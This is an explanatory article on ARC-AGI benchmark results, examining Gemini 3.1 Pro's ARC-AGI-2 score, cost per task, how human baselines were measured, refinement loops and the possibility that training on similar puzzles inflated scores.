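| GPT-5.2 | xhigh | 86.2% | 52.9% |

Out of 100 semi-private tasks, Gemini missed about two and Opus about six. That difference would not be significant even in a paired comparison. In the best case for Gemini, it solved every task that Opus solved and four more. If each of those four tasks were equally likely to favour either model, there would be about a one-in-eight chance that all four favoured the same one. Gemini's lead of nearly 12 points over GPT-5.2 is much more secure, with a *z* of about 3.2 by the unpaired method.

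Gemini 3.1 Pro could hardly have scored higher, since ARC Prize lists the best models of late 2026 all at 98.5%, including GPT-6.2, which reached 100% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. The missing 1.5 points may come from one or two tasks with ambiguous examples or a mistake in the official solution, though this cannot be confirmed from the totals alone. If 98.5% is the practical maximum, Gemini 3.1 Pro was half a task short of it in February, and no model could have beaten Opus 4.6 by more than 4.5 points.

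## What did each task cost?

Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $0.96 per task on ARC-AGI-2 and $0.52 on ARC-AGI-1, according to the ARC Prize post that thezvi quotes. Claude Opus 4.6 at high effort cost $3.47 per task on ARC-AGI-2, about 3.6 times as much. These amounts are what an outside customer would have paid for the same tokens. They don't measure how much computation Google used or what it spent on training.

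### How ARC Prize calculates the cost

AI companies charge one price for input tokens, the text a model receives, and a higher price for output tokens, the text it writes. Thinking counts as output. ARC Prize's test code keeps a dated record of both prices for each model. The calculation is then:

```
                  input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price
cost per task  =  ---------------------------------------------------------
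                                      number of tasks
```

Failed tasks count too, because the customer pays for wrong answers as well as right ones.

Google charges $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both prices rise for prompts longer than 200,000 tokens, but ARC-AGI-2 prompts are far shorter.

At $12 per million output tokens, $0.96 per task means the model wrote at most 80,000 tokens per task on average. Prompts account for a little of that cost. If the semi-private tasks resemble the public ones, which have about 1.4 test grids each, two attempts at each grid make about 2.8 requests per task. Even if every character of an average 8,000-character prompt were a separate token, the prompts for one task would cost only about 4.5 cents, leaving 91.5 cents for about 76,000 output tokens.

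Gemini therefore wrote between 76,000 and 80,000 tokens per task, or about 28,000 for each answer. An answer is a grid of at most 900 cells, so nearly all the tokens were thinking. On ARC-AGI-1, $0.52 per task buys at most about 43,000 tokens.

### Why ARC Prize plots cost beside the score

The main chart on ARC Prize's leaderboard plots score against cost per task. ARC Prize explains that intelligence means solving problems and doing so "efficiently with minimal resources".

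The cost per task also matters because a developer can often raise a score by paying for more attempts, as the o3 preview's two results on ARC-AGI-1 showed. A table of scores alone would make the more expensive run look like a better model.

After Google released the February version of Deep Think, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, made a similar point about AI tests in general. In posts that thezvi reproduces, he argued that evaluators should consider how much computation a model uses to answer, for example by asking what it could achieve with $1,000 of computation and good software around it. He said that ARC-AGI already did this but few other benchmarks did.

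Token price is a poor measure of a task's cost. Willison (2026) points out in *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”* that reasoning models may use very different numbers of tokens on the same problem. A model with cheap tokens can therefore be expensive to use if it needs many of them.

The leaderboard chart can make large differences in cost look small because its horizontal axis is logarithmic, with each gridline marking ten times the cost of the last. Opus's $3.47 is to the right of Gemini's $0.96 by only a little more than half the space between gridlines.

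### Gemini and its rivals

The table gives the cost per task for five systems on ARC-AGI-2. The last column divides that cost by the score to get the amount spent for each task solved.

| System | Score | Cost per task | Cost of 120 tasks | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% | $0.81 | $97 | $2.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 77.1% | $0.96 | $115 | $1.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (high) | 69.2% | $3.47 | $416 | $5.01 |
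| Gemini Deep Think, February 2026 | 84.6% | $13.62 | $1,634 | $16.10 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (high) | 54.2% | $15.72 | $1,886 | $29.00 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had by far the lowest cost per solved task. Its lead over Opus in score could be due to chance, but its cost advantage is more certain. Even if Opus had solved every task, it would have cost $3.47 per solved task, nearly three times as much as Gemini.

ARC Prize said in its post that Gemini 3.1 Pro pushed the *Pareto frontier* of performance and efficiency. A system is on this frontier if no other system is both cheaper and higher-scoring. Of the five systems in the table, the three Gemini systems are on it. Gemini 3 Pro was the cheapest, Deep Think had the highest score, and only Deep Think, which cost more, scored higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus 4.6 is not on the frontier because Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less and scored higher. GPT-5.2 Pro was the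 most expensive, and only Gemini 3 Pro scored lower.

A system can be on the frontier without being good value. Gemini 3 Pro is on it only because it cost 15 cents less per task than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 46 points higher.

Cost per solved task can mislead too, because it favours very cheap models that solve almost nothing. In mid-2025, ARC Prize listed xAI's Grok 3 Mini at low effort with a score of 0.4% and a cost of 1.3 cents per task. That is $3.25 per solved task, which is less than Opus 4.6, but Grok's score is equivalent to solving only about half a task out of 120. A customer could not get the other tasks solved at that price by running Grok more often. The chart avoids this problem by showing cost and score separately.

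Gemini was also relatively cheap to run on tests other than puzzles. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs models through ten tests it calls the Intelligence Index. In *Gemini Takes the Lead*, DeepLearning.AI reports that the whole set cost $892 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, $2,486 with Opus 4.6 at max effort and $2,304 with GPT-5.2 at xhigh. The open-weights model GLM-5 cost only $547 but scored lower than all three. Gemini's cost was low partly because it wrote less. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) puts its total at about 57 million tokens, fewer than other leading models used at their maximum effort.

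### The price of Deep Think's extra points

Deep Think cost 14 times as much per task as the standard Gemini 3.1 Pro and scored 7.5 points higher. Over 120 tasks, it cost about $1,519 more and solved nine more tasks, which is roughly $169 for each additional one. The standard model cost $1.25 per solved task.

Deep Think costs more than the standard model on easy tasks as well as hard ones. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and Deep Think used 138,000. At $12 per million tokens, that reasoning would cost about a tenth of a cent for the standard model and $1.66 for Deep Think. ARC Prize (2025) observed that higher reasoning modes generally write more even when a task doesn't need it. A customer could save money by trying the standard model first and using Deep Think only when the standard model's rule fails to reproduce the examples.

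Some of the costs on the leaderboard are estimates. One note reads "Provisional cost estimates based on Gemini 3 Pro pricing" and adds that ARC Prize will retest the model after its release. In a March 2026 copy of the leaderboard, preserved on Longterm Wiki's *ARC Prize* page, this note applies to the preview of Deep Think that ran on Gemini 3 Pro, but not to Gemini 3.1 Pro or the February version of Deep Think.

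The February version's cost of $13.62 per task should be treated with caution, because most customers could not buy the model by the token at launch. Google offered API access only to selected researchers, engineers and companies. If ARC Prize applied Gemini 3.1 Pro's price of $12 per million tokens, that cost would correspond to about 1.1 million tokens per task.

### How fast costs fell

Cost per task fell most on ARC-AGI-1. When ARC Prize announced GPT-5.2 Pro's results in December 2025, it said the o3 preview had scored 88% a year earlier at about $4,500 per task. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 per task, nearly 390 times cheaper. Two months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52 per task, another 22 times cheaper.

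OpenAI never sold the o3 preview, so it had no retail price and the starting cost is uncertain. If it was $20,000 per task, the higher estimate from Chollet and colleagues, the cost fell about 1,700-fold in the first year.

On ARC-AGI-2, the cost per attempted task changed much less. The biggest change was in how many tasks the models solved for the money. The table covers two model families from mid-2025 to February 2026, using figures from ARC Prize and, for Opus 4.6, DeepLearning.AI.

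| Model | Score | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | 3.8% | $0.81 | about $21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% | $0.81 | $2.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | $0.96 | $1.25 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 8.6% | $1.93 | about $22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | $5.85 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.2% | $3.47 | $5.01 |

Google's cost per task rose by less than a fifth while its score rose twentyfold. The figure of $21 per solved task for Gemini 2.5 Pro is very rough, since a score of 3.8% may be mostly noise. Anthropic's cost per task rose by 80%, but its models improved enough that each solved task became much cheaper.

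Google charged the same price per token for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so cheaper tokens do not explain the improvement. Each ARC-AGI-2 task cost 19% more with the newer model, which means it used roughly 19% more tokens. But it solved about two and a half times as many tasks, so the cost per solved task fell by about half. The increase in token use was much smaller on the Intelligence Index, at about 2%.

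High scores also became cheaper. Later in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% on ARC-AGI-2 at $1.87 per task, about a seventh of Deep Think's cost for nearly the same score. This took Deep Think off the frontier, but Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed on it for the moment because it cost about half as much as GPT-5.5. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5%. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* described the model's cost per task as negligible and its combination of price and score as the best of any model.

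### What a retail price leaves out

ARC Prize uses retail prices because they are public, so anyone can check the calculation. It does not try to estimate a company's profit margin or what the company pays to run a model. The resulting cost is useful to customers, who pay the retail price, but it is a less reliable measure of efficiency.

A company can change its prices without changing the model. Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 94.2% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. According to Willison, Google scheduled both prices to double on 1 December. A run with the same answers and the same number of tokens would then cost twice as much. Google has also scheduled prices for one of its smaller Flash models to double on 1 January 2027.

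A company can also sell tokens for less than they cost to produce, perhaps to attract customers from its rivals. If Google did this with Gemini 3.1 Pro, $0.96 understates the resources the model used, but Google's price list doesn't show whether it did. Comparisons between companies are especially uncertain because each may have a different margin. Comparing Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro is safer because Google sold both at the same price, though the two models may still need different amounts of computation per token.

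The cost per task also doesn't show what a company spent on training. The retail price may recover some of that spending, but nobody outside the company can tell how much. ARC Prize's rules for outside developers similarly cap the cost of running a submission but not the money or computation used to pre-train the models it relies on.

Training can reduce the amount of reasoning a model needs during the test. If a company trained a model on a very large number of invented grid puzzles, the model might find rules more quickly and use fewer tokens. Its score would then rise and its cost per task would fall, although the company had spent more overall. If the extra training cost $1 million, that would be more than $8,000 for each of the 120 hidden tasks, but the token price would not have to include any of it.

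## How do people score on the same puzzles?

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, it listed human scores of 100% for a "human panel (at least 2 humans)" and 60% for the average person. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 77.1% lies between them. The 100% means that at least two people solved each task, possibly a different two each time, so it isn't any one person's score.

Chollet and colleagues describe the human testers as non-experts from the general public, and between two and ten of them tried each task. The technology news site The Decoder appears to have misread the word "panel" when it reported at the launch that "a panel of 10 experts reached 100 percent".

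### How ARC Prize tested people

Between November 2024 and May 2025, ARC Prize paid 407 people to try candidate tasks. They came in groups of up to 34 to a conference room in San Diego, where each person worked alone at a computer. After a short survey and a tutorial on the software, they received tasks in random order. Participants earned $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task solved.

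Some people came more than once, for a total of 515 sessions. Participants made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids, and 62% of the attempts succeeded. Each session averaged about 26 attempts and 16 successes. The tests of models count each submitted answer as an attempt, but this study counted any look at a task that lasted more than five seconds, so someone who looked at a puzzle for ten seconds and skipped it counted as failing it.

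The median attempt took 2.3 minutes, and people who completed a task needed 2.7 minutes on average. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the next version of the benchmark, gives a longer average of about 5 minutes per ARC-AGI-2 task, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1.

Participants differed considerably in speed and accuracy, and the faster ones tended to be more accurate. Participants' occupation, programming skill, mathematical background and self-rated talent for puzzles were not clearly related to their results. Chollet and colleagues take this as a sign that the tasks measure general problem-solving rather than specialist knowledge.

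ARC Prize put the cost of the human panel at $17 per task, mostly for attendance fees. It thought the minimum cost of using people was probably $2 to $5 per task. Gemini cost $0.96 per task, less than either figure.

### Why the panel scored 100%

A group can solve every puzzle even if its members are individually far from perfect. Suppose five people try the same five puzzles:

| Person | Puzzle 1 | Puzzle 2 | Puzzle 3 | Puzzle 4 | Puzzle 5 | Score |
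|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | solved | solved | solved | – | – | 60% |
| Ben | – | solved | solved | solved | – | 60% |
| Chloe | – | – | solved | solved | solved | 60% |
| Dev | solved | – | – | solved | solved | 60% |
| Ella | solved | solved | – | – | solved | 60% |
| **Number who solved it** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | |

Everyone scores 60%, but each puzzle has three solvers, so by ARC Prize's definition the panel scores 100%.

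The human score of 100% was guaranteed because ARC Prize dropped every candidate task that fewer than two people had solved. More than 300 tasks fell short, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a LessWrong post whose author read the number from a chart in the benchmark's paper. ARC Prize's study shows that ordinary people can find the answers without training, but not that one person could find them all.

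Two solvers is also a fairly low bar. The LessWrong post points out that some very hard tasks would pass by luck. If nine people try a task and each has a one-in-nine chance of solving it, the chance that at least two succeed is:

```
1 − (8/9)⁹ − 9 × (1/9) × (8/9)⁸ ≈ 0.26
```

About a quarter of such tasks would therefore get into the benchmark, although eight out of nine people would fail them.

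### What does the average person score?

Several averages are in circulation, and they don't all measure the same thing.

| Average | What it covers | Given by |
|---|---|---|
| 53% or lower | semi-private tasks, an outside estimate | *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* |
| 60% | semi-private tasks, two answers allowed | ARC Prize, at the launch |
| 62% | all attempts, including those at discarded tasks | Chollet and colleagues |
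| 66% | public evaluation tasks | ARC Prize, in its notes on the public tasks |
| 75% | attempts at the final tasks, averaged by task | Chollet and colleagues |

The 75% is higher than the others partly because it gives every task equal weight, however many people tried it. Suppose two people try an easy task and both solve it, while eight people try a hard one and four solve it. The success rates are 100% and 50%, which average 75%, but only six of the ten attempts succeeded, or 60%. The LessWrong author suspects that the 75% also includes the large public training set, whose tasks are easier on average.

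The lowest figure comes from dividing the average number of people who solved each semi-private task by the number who tried it. The author estimated the first number from the chart as 4.8 and took the second, about nine or ten, from a post by Chollet and colleagues. If nine people tried each task, the success rate is 53%.

Nine people is probably too many. The 13,405 attempts covered 1,848 test grids, or 7.3 attempts per grid. Dividing the attempts by the 1,417 tasks mentioned in the post gives 9.5, so "nine or ten" may include some people twice because they tried two grids in one task. With 7.3 people, the author's method gives 66%, the same as ARC Prize's average for the public evaluation tasks. The estimate is still rough because the semi-private tasks may have had more or fewer testers than usual.

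The best estimate for the average participant is therefore 60% to 66%. ARC Prize published the 60% before its last round of testing, which may explain why the later figure differs. Both averages may be slightly high, because ARC Prize kept tasks that participants had solved. Some tasks got in through lucky solutions, so a new group would probably do a little worse.

### People on ARC-AGI-1

The older benchmark shows the same gap between individuals and groups. For *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) tested 1,729 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each person received five random tasks from either the public training set or the public evaluation set. Each task had no time limit and allowed three answers, and people learned after each answer whether it was right. They earned $10, plus a possible $1 bonus.

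On the 400 evaluation tasks, participants averaged 47.8% with their first answer, 60.2% within two answers and 64.2% within three. ARC Prize's launch table uses the 64.2% figure, but models get only two answers, so 60.2% is the fairer comparison.

These averages are uncertain because about a quarter of the people given evaluation tasks left before finishing. The three-answer average would have been 55.9% if they had failed all their remaining tasks and 68.9% if they had solved them all.

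The crowd workers did far better as a group. About ten people tried each evaluation task, and 98.8% of the tasks were solved by at least one person. A third of the participants solved every evaluation task they tried, and a sixth solved none.

LeGris and colleagues distinguish performance from competence, which is what people are capable of in principle. Average performance depends on who takes part, what they earn and how hard they try, so the 64.2% applies to typical online workers at that rate of pay. The 98.8% is better evidence of competence.

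The best individual scores come from two people who tried the 100 private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Chollet and colleagues report that the two scored 97% and 98% and solved all 100 tasks between them. ARC Prize has said little about who they were, and they may have been unusually good at puzzles. Still, their scores show that one person can solve nearly all of the easier benchmark.

No person has an ARC-AGI-2 score that can be compared directly with a model's. Participants in the San Diego study averaged 33 attempts each across a pool of 1,848 grids, so none of them took close to the full semi-private test.

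### Had models already passed the average person?

The LessWrong author argues that the 100% human score listed for ARC-AGI-2 on ARC Prize's leaderboard is misleading. The 98% listed for ARC-AGI-1 was one person's score, so putting 100% beside it suggests that ARC-AGI-2 is slightly easier for people, when it is harder. The author estimates that the average person scores 53% or lower. By that estimate, models had matched or passed the average person by December 2025, when GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% and Poetiq's harness for Gemini 3 Pro scored 54%. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that Poetiq also said its system exceeded human averages.

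That conclusion depends on the low estimate, because neither verified score reached ARC Prize's own human average of 60%. Land's refinement system had passed that average by 3 February 2026, with 72.9%, and the new version of Deep Think passed the 75% average a week before Gemini 3.1 Pro came out. Gemini 3.1 Pro was therefore not the first AI system to beat the average person by any of these averages.

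The human average arguably understates what people can do, because participants had only a short tutorial before they started, while Google was free to train Gemini on similar puzzles. People who had spent a week practicing on the public tasks might score much higher than 60%.

The time limit may also have lowered the average, because participants had good reason to skip hard puzzles. According to the LessWrong post, someone who has 90 minutes and is paid $5 for each solved task earns more by skipping hard puzzles than by persisting. Participants solved about one grid every five and a half minutes, so anyone who spent another 15 minutes on a difficult puzzle could have solved nearly three others in that time.

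The author also considered whether some puzzles have several equally good answers, in which case even a perfect solver would sometimes miss the one ARC Prize wanted. This now looks like a minor factor. The author predicted that no system would ever score above 95%, but the best score on ARC Prize's list by late 2026 was 95.8%. Models could hardly have scored so high if ambiguous puzzles were common, unless they had learned which answers the designers tend to prefer.

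Gemini missed credit equal to about 27 of the 120 tasks, and at least two untrained people had solved each task. So in February 2026, some members of the public could still solve puzzles in a few minutes that Gemini could not. But this comparison favors people, because it sets one model against the best results from a group. A fairer test would count the tasks that at least two out of nine or ten models had solved, but ARC Prize doesn't publish results for individual semi-private tasks.

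### Which comparison does 77.1% support?

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 11 to 17 points higher than the average participant, an untrained member of the public who spent a few minutes on each puzzle. That lead is about three to four and a half times the standard error of the model's score. Its lead over the 75% average is only 2 points, which could easily be chance, but that average probably includes easier tasks.

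The score doesn't show that Gemini was better than people at their best. Accuracy in the San Diego study averaged between 60% and 70% and varied widely, so some participants probably solved more than 77% of the tasks they tried. To find out how a capable person compares with Gemini, ARC Prize would have to let people practise on the public tasks and then take all 120 semi-private ones without a time limit.

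## Why did Gemini's score more than double in three months?

Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1%, but Google has not explained the increase. The newer model may reason better when it answers, Google may have trained it on large numbers of similar puzzles, or both. The cost figures suggest that longer thinking accounts for very little of the increase, so most of it probably came from training. Google has not disclosed whether that training included grid puzzles.

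### What Google disclosed

AI companies usually release each new model with a "model card", a short document on how they built and tested it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says the model is "based on Gemini 3 Pro" and refers readers to the older model's card for the architecture, training data and hardware.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts network, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Google first trained it on a large collection of text, code, images, audio and video. It then trained the model on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data using reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The training data also included publicly downloadable datasets and synthetic data, which AI systems generated. Either kind of data could include ARC puzzles, but neither card mentions them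 as training data.

The Gemini 3 Pro model card states under "model dependencies" that the model is not a modification of an earlier one. The Gemini 3.1 Pro model card says in the same section that the model is "based on Gemini 3 Pro". This most likely means that Google trained the existing model further, though it could also mean a new network of the same design.

Google's other statements add little. In the announcement, Google credited users' feedback and "the pace of progress". On its developer page, it promises "better thinking" and "improved token efficiency".

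### Was the jump unusual?

Rival companies' models made similar jumps at about the same time. Gains in percentage points are hard to compare when models start from different scores, so the table also gives the change in odds. The odds are the number of tasks a model solves for each one it fails. They rose 7.5-fold, from 0.45 for Gemini 3 Pro to 3.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Models | Earlier score | Later score | Gain in points | Odds multiplied by |
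|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 (max) | about 13% | 58.3% | 45 | about 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro | 31.1% | 77.1% | 46 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 17.6% | 52.9% | 35 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 (max) | 37.6% | 68.8% | 31 | 3.7 |

Any explanation that applies only to Google is therefore incomplete. OpenAI was just as vague about its own jump. According to *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, a DeepLearning.AI article, the company revealed few details about GPT-5.2 beyond "improvements across the board, including in pretraining".

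The rivals' gains don't show which explanation is right. The companies may all have become better at training models to reason. But as Chollet and colleagues note, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC-AGI scores in their model cards in 2025, so all four also had a reason to train for these puzzles.

Gemini's results on other tests are more informative, because they should have barely changed if Google had improved only the model's skill at grid puzzles. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of general capability. Gemini 3 Pro scores 153 on this index and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 156, while the best model by late 2026 scores 173. But an average can obscure large changes in individual scores, and some of those in Google's table rose a great deal.

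| Test | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming) | 2439 | 2887 | about 13 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 31.1% | 77.1% | 7.5 |
| BrowseComp (research on the web) | 59.2% | 85.9% | 4.2 |
| APEX-Agents (long professional tasks) | 18.4% | 33.5% | 2.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 43.3% | 54.2% | 1.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 37.5% | 44.4% | 1.3 |

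LiveCodeBench Pro uses Elo ratings, as chess does. Under the standard formula, a rise of 448 points multiplies the odds of success against the same opponent by 10^(448/400), or about 13. The comparison with the other rows is loose, but it shows that Gemini's dramatic improvement was not limited to ARC-AGI-2. A computer can check every answer in both programming contests and grid puzzles, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Better training of that kind could have raised both scores.

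The design of ARC-AGI-2 also turns moderate improvements in reliability into large changes in the score, because one mistake in a chain of steps makes the whole answer wrong. Suppose a task has five steps, and a model gets each one right with the same probability:

```
79% per step:   0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79  ≈  0.31
95% per step:   0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95  ≈  0.77
```

In this example, the score rises from 31% to 77%, although the chance of getting a single step right rises by only a fifth. The improvement is still substantial, since the model makes about a quarter as many errors per step. But Google's phrase "more than double the reasoning performance" would be a misleading description of it.

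### How refinement loops raise scores

Before Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, outside developers had shown that the older Gemini could score well above 31%. Their main method was the refinement loop, in which a program prompts a model for a solution, tests it against the examples, and sends back the errors with a request for a better solution.

*Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026), by the AI company Imbue, describes one such loop. For each puzzle, the loop starts with a Python program that returns the input grid unchanged. A language model receives the examples, the current program, its accuracy on each example and a picture of its output with the wrong cells marked. The model describes the rule in words and then writes a new program. Imbue runs that program on the examples, scores it and adds it to a pool. Programs with better scores are more likely to go back to the model for revision.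 The loop stops after 16 rounds, or earlier if two programs score well enough.

In the invented puzzle with the corner cell, a first program might move every other coloured cell down to the edge. It would reproduce the first and third examples but fail the second, where the 5 moves right. After getting feedback that the second example failed, the model might notice that the corner cell there is different.

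A program can fit all the examples and still fail the test. In one public task, every example has a red dividing line, but the line is yellow in one test grid and green in another, so a program that looks for red would fail. Imbue therefore bases 90% of a program's score on the examples, 7% on a model's judgement of whether the rule will carry over to the test grids, and 3% on how simple the program is.

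The best-known loop came from Poetiq. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on the semi-private tasks from 31% to 54%, and the cost per task from $0.81 to $31. According to ARC Prize (2025), Poetiq reported a similar improvement with Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 per task. The Decoder reports that Poetiq later reached 75% with GPT-5.2 at its xhigh setting for less than $8 per task, though this was on the public tasks.

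Other developers got a similar result from Gemini 3 Pro. *Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system that runs eight loops in parallel, each with up to nine rounds of repair, then votes on which two programs to submit. It averaged 52.3% with Gemini 3 Pro over repeated runs, close to Poetiq's 54%. So the older model could solve about half of these puzzles when software helped it find its mistakes.

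Developers can also raise accuracy without a loop. Land's system, which scored 72.9% at $38.99 per task, uses models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 to generate up to 29 independent solutions from text, images or code. Three judges then compare the reasoning behind all the solutions, and the system submits the two answers with the most points. Land found that repeated revision made the results worse because it reduced the variety of ideas. On hard puzzles, often only a few attempts find the correct rule.

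### Did Google build a loop into the model?

In December 2025, ARC Prize predicted that improvements of this kind would eventually move "behind the API", meaning companies would build them into the models they sell. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score two months later was well above Poetiq's 54% and appears to fulfil that prediction.

The cost figures suggest that Gemini 3.1 Pro does not simply run a loop like Poetiq's. That loop made each task 38 times as expensive, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's cost per task was only 19% higher than its predecessor's, at the same price per token. Its token use on the Intelligence Index rose by about 2%. Google could in principle run extra computation without charging for it, and ARC Prize would not see it. But Google would then be paying for a lot of computation on every request, and nothing it has published suggests this.

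Poetiq's result also allows a rough estimate of how much the extra tokens raised Gemini's score. A 38-fold increase is a little more than five doublings, and it added 23 points, or about 4.4 points per doubling. At that rate, 19% more tokens would add about one point. The actual rise was 46 points, so almost all of it must come from how the model used each token.

A model can do some of what a loop does while it is thinking. Chollet and colleagues found passages in which commercial models checked a solution, rejected it and looked for another. In one passage, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote "I need to re-examine the box configuration". A model that detects its errors sooner, or starts with better guesses, needs fewer tokens to reach the right rule.

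Companies can train this skill by running an expensive loop during development, then training the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. The cost of the search is then part of the training budget, and the customer pays for a short piece of reasoning. One of ARC Prize's award-winning papers from 2025 demonstrated the method on a small scale. Its system, SOAR, trained a language model on the model's own attempts at solutions and raised open-source systems' scores on ARC-AGI-1 to as much as 52%.

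Test results suggest that Gemini 3.1 Pro is more than Gemini 3 Pro with a loop added. *PoTRE* (2026) describes a harness that combines the answers of several copies of a model, each given different instructions. With this harness and one final answer per task, Gemini 3 Pro solved 40 of the 120 public tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 94. The gap between the two models was as wide as it was without the harness.

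Imbue's results provide the other comparison. If Gemini 3.1 Pro already did everything a refinement loop does, an outside loop should hardly help it.

| Model | Alone | With Imbue's loop | Share of missed credit recovered | Cost per task with the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.1% | 34.0% | 25% | $2.67 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0% | 61.4% | 42% | $2.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.1% | 95.1% | 59% | $8.71 |

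All of these scores are for the public tasks. The loop added only 7 points to Gemini 3.1 Pro's score, but that was 59% of the points the model had missed. The 59% is imprecise because it represents only about eight tasks out of 14, but the loop clearly found errors that the model had not caught by itself.

It is still unclear which problems Google used to train the model's reasoning. If it used mathematics and programming, the ARC-AGI-2 score reflects a skill that carried over to unfamiliar puzzles, but if it used millions of coloured grids, the score partly reflects practice on similar puzzles.

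### Did Gemini already know the format?

There is good evidence that the Gemini models had seen ARC data before the jump. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think in late 2025, the prompt contained grids of digits and did not mention ARC or colours. Yet the model's reasoning included "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC's software uses these colours to display 3 and 6.

A lucky guess is unlikely, because even a model that had the list of ten colours but not their order would match two given digits to their colours only about once in 90 tries. ARC Prize concluded that ARC data was "well represented in the underlying model".

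The passage doesn't show how the model learned the colours. The puzzles have been online since 2019, along with software, papers and discussions that use the same colours, so the model could have learned that 3 is green from ordinary web text, without practising any puzzles.

The standard Gemini 3 Pro scored only 31.1%, although it came from the same generation as the Deep Think version that named the colours. Knowing the format was therefore not enough for a high score, and it cannot explain the rise to 77.1% unless Google added much more ARC-style training between the two models.

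Google lists January 2025 as Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge cutoff, two months before ARC-AGI-2 came out. The model's training data could still have included many of the tasks, because 767 of the 1,000 public training tasks in ARC-AGI-2 came from ARC-AGI-1, according to *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026). A cutoff also usually describes the first stage of training, and a company can add newer material later.

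OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 were trained on public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, according to ARC Prize and Anthropic sources cited in *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026). Beger, Yi and Mitchell think other leading models probably were too.

### How can a model overfit to puzzles it has never seen?

In machine learning, overfitting usually means a model has memorised its training examples and does badly on new ones. ARC-AGI-2's hidden tasks protect against this. ARC Prize believes reasoning models made another kind of overfitting possible, in which a model learns the style of puzzle so thoroughly that few new examples are unfamiliar.

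*ARC-AGI-3* describes how this could happen:

1. A model invents new puzzles in the style of the public ones.
2. The model tries to solve them.
3. A program checks the solutions.
4. The company trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions.
5. The improved model repeats the process.

ARC Prize says that this can scale to millions of puzzles. As a simplified example, suppose designers build every puzzle from three operations in a row, such as "crop", "rotate" and "recolour", and choose each from a list of 50. That gives 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 combinations, so a million invented puzzles would cover each one eight times on average. The hidden puzzles would still use unpublished grids, but the model would have practised nearly every rule in them.

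Real ARC tasks are more varied than this, and no list of 50 operations would cover them all. But partial coverage helps, because a model that has practised two of a puzzle's three operations only has to work out the third.

The winning entry in the 2025 competition shows that practice on similar puzzles raises scores. The team, NVARC, used a model with 4 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. It trained the model on large numbers of synthetic puzzles, then on each test puzzle's examples. The system scored 24% on the private set at $0.20 per task. In May 2025, no system had scored above 3% on ARC-AGI-2.

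ARC Prize wrote in December 2025 that it believed this kind of overfitting was happening to both versions of the benchmark, "either incidentally or intentionally, we cannot tell". It said it did not know how much the effect raised scores. The only evidence it gave was the colour names, which show exposure to ARC data but not practice on millions of puzzles.

### What happens when the symbols change?

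The digits in an ARC grid are only labels, so a solver that relies on the rule should do equally well with other symbols. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT-5.2 at medium effort in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They replaced each digit with a punctuation mark or similar symbol, so that the row `[4,0,0,0]` became `[#,!,!,!]`, and ran each version of the public evaluation tasks twice.

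| Tasks | Digits, two runs | Symbols, two runs | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2%, 80.8% | 63.2%, 67.1% | about 14 points |
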